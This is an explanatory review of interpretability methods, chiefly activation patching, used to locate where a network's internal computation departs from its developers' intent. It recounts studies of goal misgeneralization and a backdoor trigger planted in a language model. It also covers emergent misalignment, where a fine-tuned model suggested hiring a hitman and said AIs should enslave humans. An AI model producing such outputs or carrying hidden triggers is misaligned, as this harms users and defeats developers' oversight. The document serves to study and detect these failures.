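# Activation patching, influence functions and feature visualization: finding where a network's internal representations diverge from its intended objective

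## What it means for a network's internals to diverge from its intended objective

Activation patching, influence functions and feature visualization are methods for studying what a neural network computes between its input and its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Large language models have billions of them. An automatic procedure called training adjusts the parameters until the network does well on a measure its developers chose. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review of attempts to reverse-engineer such networks, points out that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces.

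A network can score well while computing something its developers did not intend, and the difference may appear only later, on inputs unlike those in training. Researchers use activation patching, influence functions and feature visualization to look for that difference inside the network.

### Why a good score does not fix the computation

The measure is usually a loss, a single number that is low when the outputs match the desired ones. For a language model, the loss on each word is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. Training computes the gradient on a batch of examples, moves every parameter a small step in the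 direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. In reinforcement learning, a reward replaces the list of desired outputs, and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

Loss and reward depend on outputs. Two networks that give the same outputs on the training examples get the same score, whatever happens in between. (Many training setups also penalise large parameters, which favours some internal solutions over others, but such a penalty carries no information about what the developers meant.)

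*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example using networks trained to add numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap round to 0 after 58, as hours wrap round after 12. The networks usually arranged the numbers on circles. On an ordinary clock face, the number t sits at 30t degrees, and there are two ways to add 10 and 3. The Clock algorithm adds their angles, 300° and 90°, to get 390°, which is 30° past a full turn, so the answer is 1. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points, which lies on a line through the centre at 15°. The midpoint of any other pair that sums to 1, such as 0 and 1 or 5 and 8, lies on the same line, so the network only has to identify that line to find the answer.

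The scores that the two algorithms give to a candidate answer c are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the spacing of the numbers on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza score does not contain c. It changes how confident the network is and leaves the top answer alone, except where the factor is zero (1 and 7 sit opposite each other on the clock face, so their midpoint is the centre and every candidate ties). Real networks get round this by running several circles with different spacings at once. Zhong and colleagues found the Clock in a network with the usual attention mechanism. In a variant with that mechanism held constant, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores once they isolated a single circle, against 75% for the Clock.

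How different the two are is debatable. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that, at a more abstract level, both carry out the same procedure, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Whether they count as the same computation therefore depends on how finely one describes them.

Testing a network from the outside cannot always settle which computation it performs. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) constructs two systems, a network with feedback loops and a one-way chain, whose outputs follow exactly the same law at a chosen delay. No number of input-output trials at that delay can tell them apart. Recording one internal unit separates them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, though some partial recordings are as uninformative as behaviour. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) analyses deep linear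 networks, which are simple enough to study exactly, and finds that solutions with the same function and the same minimum error can differ in their internal representations and in their sensitivity to noise.

Ordinary training leaves such differences too. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of networks with different training histories after 10,000 further shared updates. Their average accuracies were 98.6% and 98.5%, but their internal representations still differed measurably, and the paired networks disagreed on 2.7% of inputs. One question Levine (2026) poses to mathematicians in *Math for AI safety* is how training selects one of the many algorithms that fit the data.

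These differences can be harmless, since the Clock and Pizza algorithms both add. They become a problem when two computations give the same outputs on the training data but different outputs on other inputs that matter.

### A maze agent that heads for the corner

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The cheese was in the upper right corner of every training maze. When they put the cheese in random places, the agent still navigated the maze competently, but it went past the cheese to the upper right corner.

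Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent still acts capably in the new setting but earns little reward, because it appears to optimise a different reward from the one in training. The reward it was meant to maximise is the intended objective, and the one its behaviour fits is the behavioural objective. To distinguish this failure from incompetence, they test whether the agent's path is more probable under a mixture of goal-pursuing policies than under a mixture of policies without goals. The corner-seeking agent passes this test, while an agent stuck against a wall fails it. The failure also differs from one caused by a badly written reward, since the reward here was correct and the agent would have scored poorly on it in the new mazes.

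For this divergence to occur, the training environment must be varied enough to teach general skill, and some proxy must track the intended objective during training but differ from it later. Networks tend to learn the proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended objective. More varied training helps. In the platform game CoinRun, where the coin was otherwise always at the far right, moving it in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for the coin much more often.

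The agent's behavior is more complex than simply heading for the corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a version of the agent trained with the cheese anywhere in the top-right 5×5 region. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, the agent reached the cheese 71% of the time, and more often when the cheese was nearby.

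The CoinRun agent might have learned to move right, or to move to the tall wall where the coin used to be. The two look identical in the training levels, so Langosco and colleagues tested them by making the wall permeable. The agent walked through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. But the critic, the component that estimates future reward and guides the rest of the model during training, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. Two parts of one model had learned different proxies, so the network may not have a single goal.

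### Narrow training with broad effects

The second case comes from language models. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security hole and no comment pointing it out. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also told a user who was tired of her husband to consider a hitman, and said that AIs should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

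In Betley and colleagues' control runs, training on secure code did not cause emergent misalignment, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, say for a class on security. They infer that the intent implied by the examples matters, as well as the content. Other groups got the same result with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips for extreme sports, so the training data doesn't have to be code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it with wrong answers in eight fields, including car maintenance, and found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

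This is called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest definition so far. It requires that fine-tuning increase misaligned behaviour, that both the prompts and the harmful content lie outside the fine-tuning domain, and that the change not be a mere loss of capability. A model trained on bad medical advice therefore does not qualify just by giving more of it. Betley and colleagues distinguish emergent misalignment from goal misgeneralization because the harmful behaviour is diffuse and serves no evident goal. Unlike the maze agent, which competently pursued one wrong goal, an emergently misaligned model does what its fine-tuning rewarded and also a great deal that no training example showed.

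Researchers agree less on how robust the effect is. Domingues and colleagues compared eight models and thirteen datasets and found that models that misbehave at nearly the same overall rate can do so in quite different ways, which the rate alone doesn't show. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect with risky financial advice. About 40 examples of good advice then seemed to correct the model, and further bad advice did not bring the problem back. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the lengths were matched, bad advice misaligned the model again, so the apparently quick and lasting correction owed much to answer length.

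### The parts of a network

Looking for either failure inside a network requires a few terms. A network is made of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Unlike the network's parameters, which are fixed once training ends, activations change with each input. A neuron is a single position in a layer's list of activations.

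Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, at each token position. Each layer reads this vector and adds its result to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention heads move information between positions. In "Anna lost her keys", a head might carry information about Anna to the position of "her".

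A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Features usually don't correspond to single neurons. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that individual neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and that whole layers are too coarse a unit. Features seem more often to correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons. The strength of a feature can be calculated by multiplying each neuron's activation by the matching entry in the direction and adding the results. For example, activations (3, 1) along the direction (0.6, 0.8) give 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

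A network can also use directions to represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions in a plane, 120° apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which a simple threshold removes. When several features are active at once, their readings interfere, so this works only if few features are active on any given input.

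A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network designed to undo this packing. It takes in activations x, computes a long list z of strengths, most of them zero, and rebuilds x as a sum of dictionary directions weighted by z. Each dictionary entry is called an SAE latent. Many latents appear to match single concepts, though many others don't. The reconstruction also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which replacing activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from an SAE of 16 million latents raised the model's loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

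Steering means adding a multiple of some direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtracting it, and watching how the behaviour changes.

### Three questions, and who supplies the intended objective

Suppose the fine-tuned model has just recommended the hitman. Activation patching can test which component causes the answer by replacing an activation in that run with the corresponding one from a run where the answer is harmless, then measuring how much the output changes. Influence functions can help trace the answer to training data. They use gradients and the curvature of the loss to estimate how the answer's probability would change if a given training example had counted for more or less. Feature visualization finds or generates inputs that strongly activate a chosen component, to show what it responds to. Researchers can use one of these methods to find that a component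 carries the harmful answer and still not know what it does on other inputs or which training examples shaped it.

None of the three methods specifies what the developers wanted, so a person has to supply that. In activation patching, they do so by choosing the two inputs and the output to measure. If the inputs differ in tone as well as honesty, the result reflects both. An influence score measures a training example's effect on whichever behaviour the person queries, so a query about a given sentence also turns up examples that made it more likely for uninteresting reasons, such as shared vocabulary. In feature visualization, the person chooses which unit or concept to examine, then decides whether what activates it is a problem.

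In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the developers intended the agent to seek lines rather than yellow things, and inspecting the network cannot reveal which they intended.

The choice is easier to overlook with language models. Wang and colleagues measured misalignment with 44 prompts and an automatic grader, which they set to count malicious, illegal or unethical answers. A model that merely expressed a desire for more power did not count as misaligned. Someone who thinks it should count would be looking for the causes of a somewhat different behaviour.

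### Representing a concept and acting on it

A network must represent deception in some form to detect a lie in someone else's email, so finding a "deception" direction inside it is not evidence that the network itself deceives. Evidence from probes, small classifiers that researchers train to read a concept off the activations, is limited in a similar way. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations, and the network may not use the information a probe finds. For example, Mini and colleagues found that the maze agent has internal channels that track the cheese, but it often goes to the corner.

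Wang and colleagues did not assume that a latent caused misbehavior just because its activation rose after fine-tuning. They ran the model on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning, ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder by how much their average activation had risen, and kept 1,000 of the 2.1 million as candidates. They then steered with the top latents, and called a latent causally relevant only if adding it made the original model misbehave and subtracting it made the fine-tuned model behave better. The "misaligned persona" latents met both conditions. Because steering strongly enough along almost any direction makes a model's output incoherent, they capped the share of incoherent answers at 10%.

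## Activation patching, step by step

Unlike steering, activation patching inserts activations from another run of the same network on a different input. If the output changes, the inserted activation carried some of the difference between the two inputs.

### Swapping one activation

A common test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers and 12 attention heads per layer. Given the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model favours "Mary" as the next word. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives the corrupted prompt, whose natural continuation is "John".

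1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the stored clean one. Let the later layers compute from the altered value.
4. Measure how far the output has moved towards the clean answer.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component of interest.

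The overwritten activation can be as large as the whole residual stream at one token position or as small as a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise starting with large pieces and moving to smaller ones where patching has an effect.

Step 4 needs a number. Before a language model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is the logit difference, which is positive when the model favours "Mary". To make results comparable between prompts, researchers usually normalise it:

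effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run. The effect is (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75, so patching this one activation restored three quarters of the logit difference lost to corruption. An effect of 0 means the patch didn't change the logit difference, and 1 means it restored the clean value. The effect can also fall outside that range. If the patched logit difference were −2, the effect would be −0.25, because the patch moved the output further from the clean answer. The effects of separate components don't have to add up to 1, since later components depend on earlier ones.

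In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used the same measure on a model with 8 billion parameters. Its developers had planted a backdoor, a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model switch from English to French. The logit difference here compared a set of French words with a set of English ones. The last layer's MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token position separately) restored about 62% of the difference on its own. In the early layers, where the model assembles the phrase, no single attention head restored more than about 3%.

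### From drug trials to stored facts

Activation patching comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly. It may also give patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin may affect the disease too. Aspirin is then a mediator, and the drug's effect through aspirin is an indirect effect.

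Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as mediators between a language model's input and its output. After "The nurse said that", their model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To measure the indirect effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt and patched in the neuron's value from the "man" run. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. These comparisons are possible because a researcher can run the same model on both prompts, whereas a drug trial cannot give the same patient both treatments from the same starting point. They found that a small share of the components accounted for much of the gender effect.

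In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) turned this into causal tracing, a method for finding where a model recalls facts. A typical prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", with "Seattle" as the answer. For the corrupted run, they added random noise to the input embeddings of the subject's name. They then restored clean activations and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at a single place, layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 of those points, or about 47%. Restoring MLP outputs at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs brought back only 1.6. Meng and colleagues inferred that MLPs in the middle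 layers recall facts about a subject as the model processes the end of its name.

### Restoring a behaviour and breaking it

Causal tracing puts clean activations into a corrupted run. If the behaviour comes back, the inserted activations were sufficient to restore it. The reverse method puts corrupted activations into a clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the original activations were necessary for it. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising, and they stress that neither result implies the other.

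For example, suppose components A and B both feed component C, and only C is connected to the output. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In one version of the network, C computes A AND B, so it is 1 only when both inputs are 1. In the other, C computes A OR B, so it is 1 when either input is 1.

| | Clean value into the corrupted run | Corrupted value into the clean run |
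|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | Only C restores the output | A, B and C each break it |
| C = A OR B | A, B and C each restore it | Only C breaks it |

Patching A's clean value into the corrupted run doesn't change the AND network's output, because B is still 0. The OR network has the same problem in the other direction, since patching A's corrupted value into the clean run has no effect while B is still 1. A researcher who patched in only one direction would therefore miss A and B in one of the two networks. For this reason, the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) treats denoising as more informative when components are redundant, and noising as more informative when they depend on one another.

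A component can be sufficient to restore the answer even when other components do most of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". Restoring only the neuron recovers the answer, because its clean value already reflects the head's effect. Restoring only the head does nothing if "Peace" is still missing. Noising detects the head, the neuron and both words.

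Showing that a component is necessary can be just as uninformative. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the residual stream at the last token position, at any layer, the model stopped switching to French. But the model predicts the next word from everything it has gathered at that position, so the corruption also damaged its other abilities.

The two runs can also differ in how many examples the prompt contains. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave the small model Gemma 2-2B patterns of three arbitrary tokens in which the third repeated the first. After one example, the model completed a new pattern correctly 17% of the time. Inserting the activations of selected heads from a run with ten examples raised that to 88%. With no examples, the patch raised accuracy from 1% to 56%, while patching random heads left it below 1%.

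Such a patch might just carry over the answer from the source run. Wessel checked this by taking activations from runs whose examples used entirely different tokens. For the heads thought to carry the rule, patching in these activations still produced 69% of the one-example improvement seen with activations from matching examples. The rule in the source run also determined the answer. Given the same prompt without examples, the model answered with the first token when the activations came from a run where the third token repeated the first, and with the second token when they came from a run where the third repeated the second.

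### What to insert and what to measure

Researchers also have no agreed way to choose the replacement, as Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*. The simplest choice is zero. Suppose a head's output along some direction is 10 on the clean prompt, 8 on the corrupted one and 9 on average over many prompts. The later layers have been trained on values around 9, and replacing the output with zero removes all of that, including the part unrelated to the difference between the prompts. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results.

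Replacing an activation with its average over a set of prompts keeps what the prompts have in common and removes what varies, so the choice of prompts matters. Sentences like the John and Mary example always repeat one name, so an average over them would preserve the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names.

Adding noise to the input, as in causal tracing, requires no second prompt, but the noise level must be chosen carefully. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) reports that with noise only slightly weaker than Meng and colleagues used, the model sometimes still answered correctly. Strong noise, like replacing activations with zeros, can push later layers into states that never occur in normal use.

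A matched prompt changes one feature of the original and keeps the rest the same. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching between the first prompt and its Italian translation finds components that deal with the language. A component that represents only that the answer should be a place has much the same activation in both English prompts, so patching between them won't reveal it. Matched prompts are usually recommended because of this selectivity, but the researcher must know what each pair can't reveal. The two prompts also normally need the same number of tokens, so that every activation has a counterpart.

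Sometimes the pairs come from existing data. *reward-lens* (2026) is a software library for studying reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. It uses an answer that people preferred as the clean input and one they rejected as the corrupted input. The two answers may differ in much more than quality.

The choice of metric can also change the result. Probability responds unevenly to equal changes in logit difference. Suppose a model chooses only between "Mary" and "John". If a head raises the logit difference from −1 to 1, the probability of "Mary" rises from 27% to 73%. If the head raises it from 5 to 7, the probability rises only from 99.3% to 99.9%. Measured by logit difference, the head's effect is 2 in both cases. Using logit difference also excludes components that make both names more likely, such as one that only predicts that a name comes next.

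Logit difference can rise even when a patch restores nothing, because a patch that only damages the corrupted run can lower the logit of the wrong answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the logits of the correct and wrong answers separately to catch this.

### Patching a path or a direction

Ordinary patching changes a component and lets the change spread through all later layers. Suppose head A adds 2 to the logit difference directly and also causes head B to add 3. Removing A's contribution lowers the logit difference by 5, but this total doesn't show that B was involved. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, measures one route at a time. If B keeps its original value while A changes, the logit difference falls by only 2, A's direct effect.

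The researcher chooses a sending head and a receiving component, then runs the model on the original prompt and on a new one, storing both sets of activations. In a third run, on the original prompt, the researcher replaces the sender's output with its value from the new prompt, holds all other heads at their original values, and records the receiver's input. Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute in this run, so a path may pass through them. In a fourth run, only the receiver gets this altered input, and everything after it computes normally. The change in the output is the effect of the path from sender to receiver.

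Patches can also be narrower than a whole component. Since features seem to correspond to directions, a researcher can replace the activation along one direction and leave the rest as it was. With v a direction of length 1,

patched = corrupted + (v · clean − v · corrupted) v

If v = (0.6, 0.8), a clean activation of (3, 1) has strength 2.6 along v, and a corrupted activation of (1, 0) has strength 0.6. The patch adds the difference, 2.0 times v, to the corrupted activation, which gives (2.2, 1.6). The result has the clean activation's strength along v and matches the corrupted activation perpendicular to v. For a subspace spanned by several mutually perpendicular directions, the researcher does the same for each direction.

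Activation patching is often called interchange intervention when researchers use it to test whether a component or subspace holds a particular variable. If a subspace holds the position of the repeated name, swapping in its value from another sentence should make the model answer as though the repeated name were in the position it has in that sentence. The subspace may come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder or an automatic search for whatever changes the output most, although a search can find subspaces that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

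### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues used these methods to find a circuit for indirect object identification, which means completing sentences like the one about John and Mary with the name of the person who receives the object. They treat the model as a graph, with components such as attention heads as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a part of that graph responsible for a behaviour. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task because the answer is a single token, the sentences vary in controlled ways, and earlier work found a circuit to compare against.

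Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, using sentences with three unrelated names as the new prompts. When they path patched from each head to the logits, only a few heads had large effects. Three of these, in layers 9 and 10, directed most of their attention to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to, so the team named them Name Mover Heads. Two others lowered the logit of the name they attended to. It is unclear why the model has these two heads, but Wang and colleagues guess that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

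Next they looked for what directs the Name Movers to "Mary". An attention head compares a query vector, computed at the current position, with a key vector at each earlier position, and the better the match, the more it copies from that position. They patched paths into the Name Movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect where the Name Movers attend. Patching these four made the Name Movers pay more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Wang and colleagues named them S-Inhibition Heads because they suppress attention to the subject.

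Patching paths into the S-Inhibition Heads then revealed earlier heads that detect the repetition of "John". Some attend from the second "John" to the first. Others attend to the word after the first "John", using information that a still earlier set of heads had placed there. The circuit as a whole detects the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the other name.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs with outputs from altered versions of the same sentences to find out what information the heads pass on. Using random names in the same positions lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping the first two names, which put the repeated name in the other position, lowered it to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". The heads therefore carry both the identity of the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more.

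When Wang and colleagues removed all three of the seemingly indispensable Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. This is the same redundancy as in the OR network, but in a real model. The final circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, eight of which are these backups.

When everything outside the circuit is set to its average, the circuit keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues call this faithfulness. It is a weak test, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, despite omitting heads that the model uses. They therefore added a completeness test, which checks whether removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model has the same effect on both. The circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random. But a deliberate search for bad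 cases found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit's and the model's logit differences up to 3.09 apart, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference, so the circuit still lacks something important. It also leaves out the MLPs, and the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

Wang and colleagues did use the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model relies on repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. When they added the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. An extra mention of John had no such effect. They concede that someone could have found these sentences without knowing the circuit.

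### How far the choices change the answer

Zhang and Nanda tested how much such findings depend on the details of the method. They varied the corruption, the metric and the number of layers they patched at once, on GPT-2 models and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They always inserted clean activations into corrupted runs.

They first tested factual recall on 145 pairs of equal-length prompts. When they added noise to the subject's name, restoring MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL gave a clear peak around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had found. When they replaced the name with another one, the peak almost vanished. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement. But for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, replacing the numbers gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did.

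The metric affected which token seemed to matter. With replaced names and probability as the metric, the MLPs at the last token of the subject's name had 4.33 times the total effect of those at its middle tokens. With logit difference, the ratio was 1.22. With noise and logit difference, it was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect. Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring five together produced a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of five separate patches, and that single layers showed only a weak peak. The sharp localization to one token and a narrow band of layers is therefore due in large part to the method, though middle-layer MLPs may well help to recall facts.

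They then tried to recover the circuit for identifying indirect objects by patching heads one at a time. When they corrupted the second mention of the subject, no combination of corruption method and metric found more than one of the three Name Movers. When they corrupted the first two names instead, most combinations found all three, but none found the S-Inhibition Heads. Corrupting different tokens traced different information. Earlier, path patching and extensive manual inspection had found both sets of heads.

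Probability also missed some of the negative heads, which are attention heads that work against the right answer. When the corrupted prompt replaced the subject, the probability of the original answer averaged only 3%, so a patch could lower it by at most 3 percentage points on average, and the metric missed one of the two negative heads. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, the probability was 0.05% and the metric missed both. Logit difference detected them because it has no lower bound.

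Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting the input with matched prompts rather than noise. Restoring the S-Inhibition Heads' values gave a normalised effect of 1.04 when they swapped the names but only 0.49 when they added noise, which suggests that the noise also disturbed other parts of the circuit. They also recommend using logit difference as the metric, patching single layers before groups of layers, and corrupting different tokens in turn, because a component that one choice of tokens fails to reveal may be central under another.

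## When a patched activation gives a misleading answer

Even with well-matched prompts and a suitable metric, a patch can change the output for reasons that have little to do with how the network normally works. The risk is greater when researchers search automatically for a direction to patch, because the search selects any direction that changes the output.

### A direction the network doesn't normally use

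Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show the problem in a small network. It takes a number x and computes three hidden activations, (x, 0, x). The output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output always equals x. Only the third unit carries x to the output. The first unit also holds x but has an output weight of 0, and the second could change the output but is always 0.

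Suppose a researcher patches activations from x = 5 into the run on x = 1. Copying the third unit changes the activations from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Copying only the first unit or only the second leaves the output at 1.

Now suppose the researcher patches along v = (0.71, 0.71), the diagonal between the first two units. The two activations are (5, 0) and (1, 0) on those units, so their strengths along v are 3.54 and 0.71. The difference is 2.83, and adding 2.83 times v to (1, 0) gives (3, 2). The full activation is now (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

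This patch has the same effect as copying the third unit, even though it doesn't change that unit. The first unit supplies the difference between the two inputs, and the second turns it into a change in the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Patching along the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), would lower the output by 4, so the two effects cancel when a researcher copies both units in full.

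Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small with the sentences about John and Mary. The S-Inhibition Heads send the position of the repeated name to the Name Movers through the residual stream. The MLP in layer 8 lies between them but seems to play little part. The researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it produces the desired output, to find one direction in the MLP's activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP has 3,072 activations but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on later layers.

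The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| | Learned direction | Same direction without its ignored part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component of that direction that later layers ignore, and copying the MLP's whole activation slightly favoured the right name. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found an even more effective direction when the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones. The effect therefore seems to depend more on the MLP's place in the network than on anything the MLP learned.

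The residual-stream direction is the paper's success case. Later components together read every part of the residual stream, so the paper counted a part of this direction as ignored if the Name Movers' queries ignore it. Removing that part made little difference. The direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one that most affects where the Name Movers attend (1 would mean identical, and random directions average about 0.03). The S-Inhibition Heads write to it, as expected from the known circuit.

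### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, reject the label "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think such directions reflect how a network represents information.

In the toy network, Makelov and colleagues consider the third unit the correct answer, but the test from the table fails to single it out. The output depends only on the activation's strength along (0, 2, 1). The part of the third unit's direction that lies along this line is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would reject the correct direction. By the same arithmetic, the misleading diagonal keeps 40%. Patching along a direction normally requires rescaling it to length 1, but this restores the full effect for both shortened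 directions, so the test no longer distinguishes them.

Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the hidden layer's axes makes the diagonal the faithful direction. Their evidence from GPT-2 is stronger because copying the whole MLP there doesn't move the answer towards the wrong name, whereas copying the whole hidden layer in the toy network also gives 5.

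Wu and colleagues also object that patching the MLP direction made the model choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. They take this as a failure to find any structure. But a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half the logit difference between the two names without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues argue that the MLP patch's 46.7% reduction in logit difference still matters because several components normally share the signal, and three with that effect would together change the answer. A researcher who required patches to change the answer at a high rate would have discarded this direction, but that requirement alone doesn't always catch misleading patches.

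In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions where patching changed the model's answer about a fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, even though copying the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. Wu and colleagues reply that each direction was trained on a single pair of facts, so it may only produce the other fact's answer and would probably fail on new facts.

Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, then became a co-author of the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), also titled *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. That version keeps the word "illusion" but suggests that the effect is strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. It recommends searching in the residual stream, where no signal at that position can bypass the patch, and checking how a direction works as well as its effect on the output.

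A search can also exaggerate an effect at a place that the network does use. Even in the success case, patching the learned direction removed more of the logit difference than patching the whole residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%). *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. In the toy network, the two diagonals and the third unit contribute 4, −4 and 4, for a total change of 4. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the remaining parts must have a net effect in the opposite direction, so a larger effect doesn't mean that the part isolates the concept better.

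In Tanyel and Ayvaz's tests on fourteen models at the last state before the output, distributed alignment search (DAS) produced directions whose effects far exceeded that of replacing the whole input. They trace much of the excess to the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they trained the directions to match the whole input's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared.

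### Activations the network never produces

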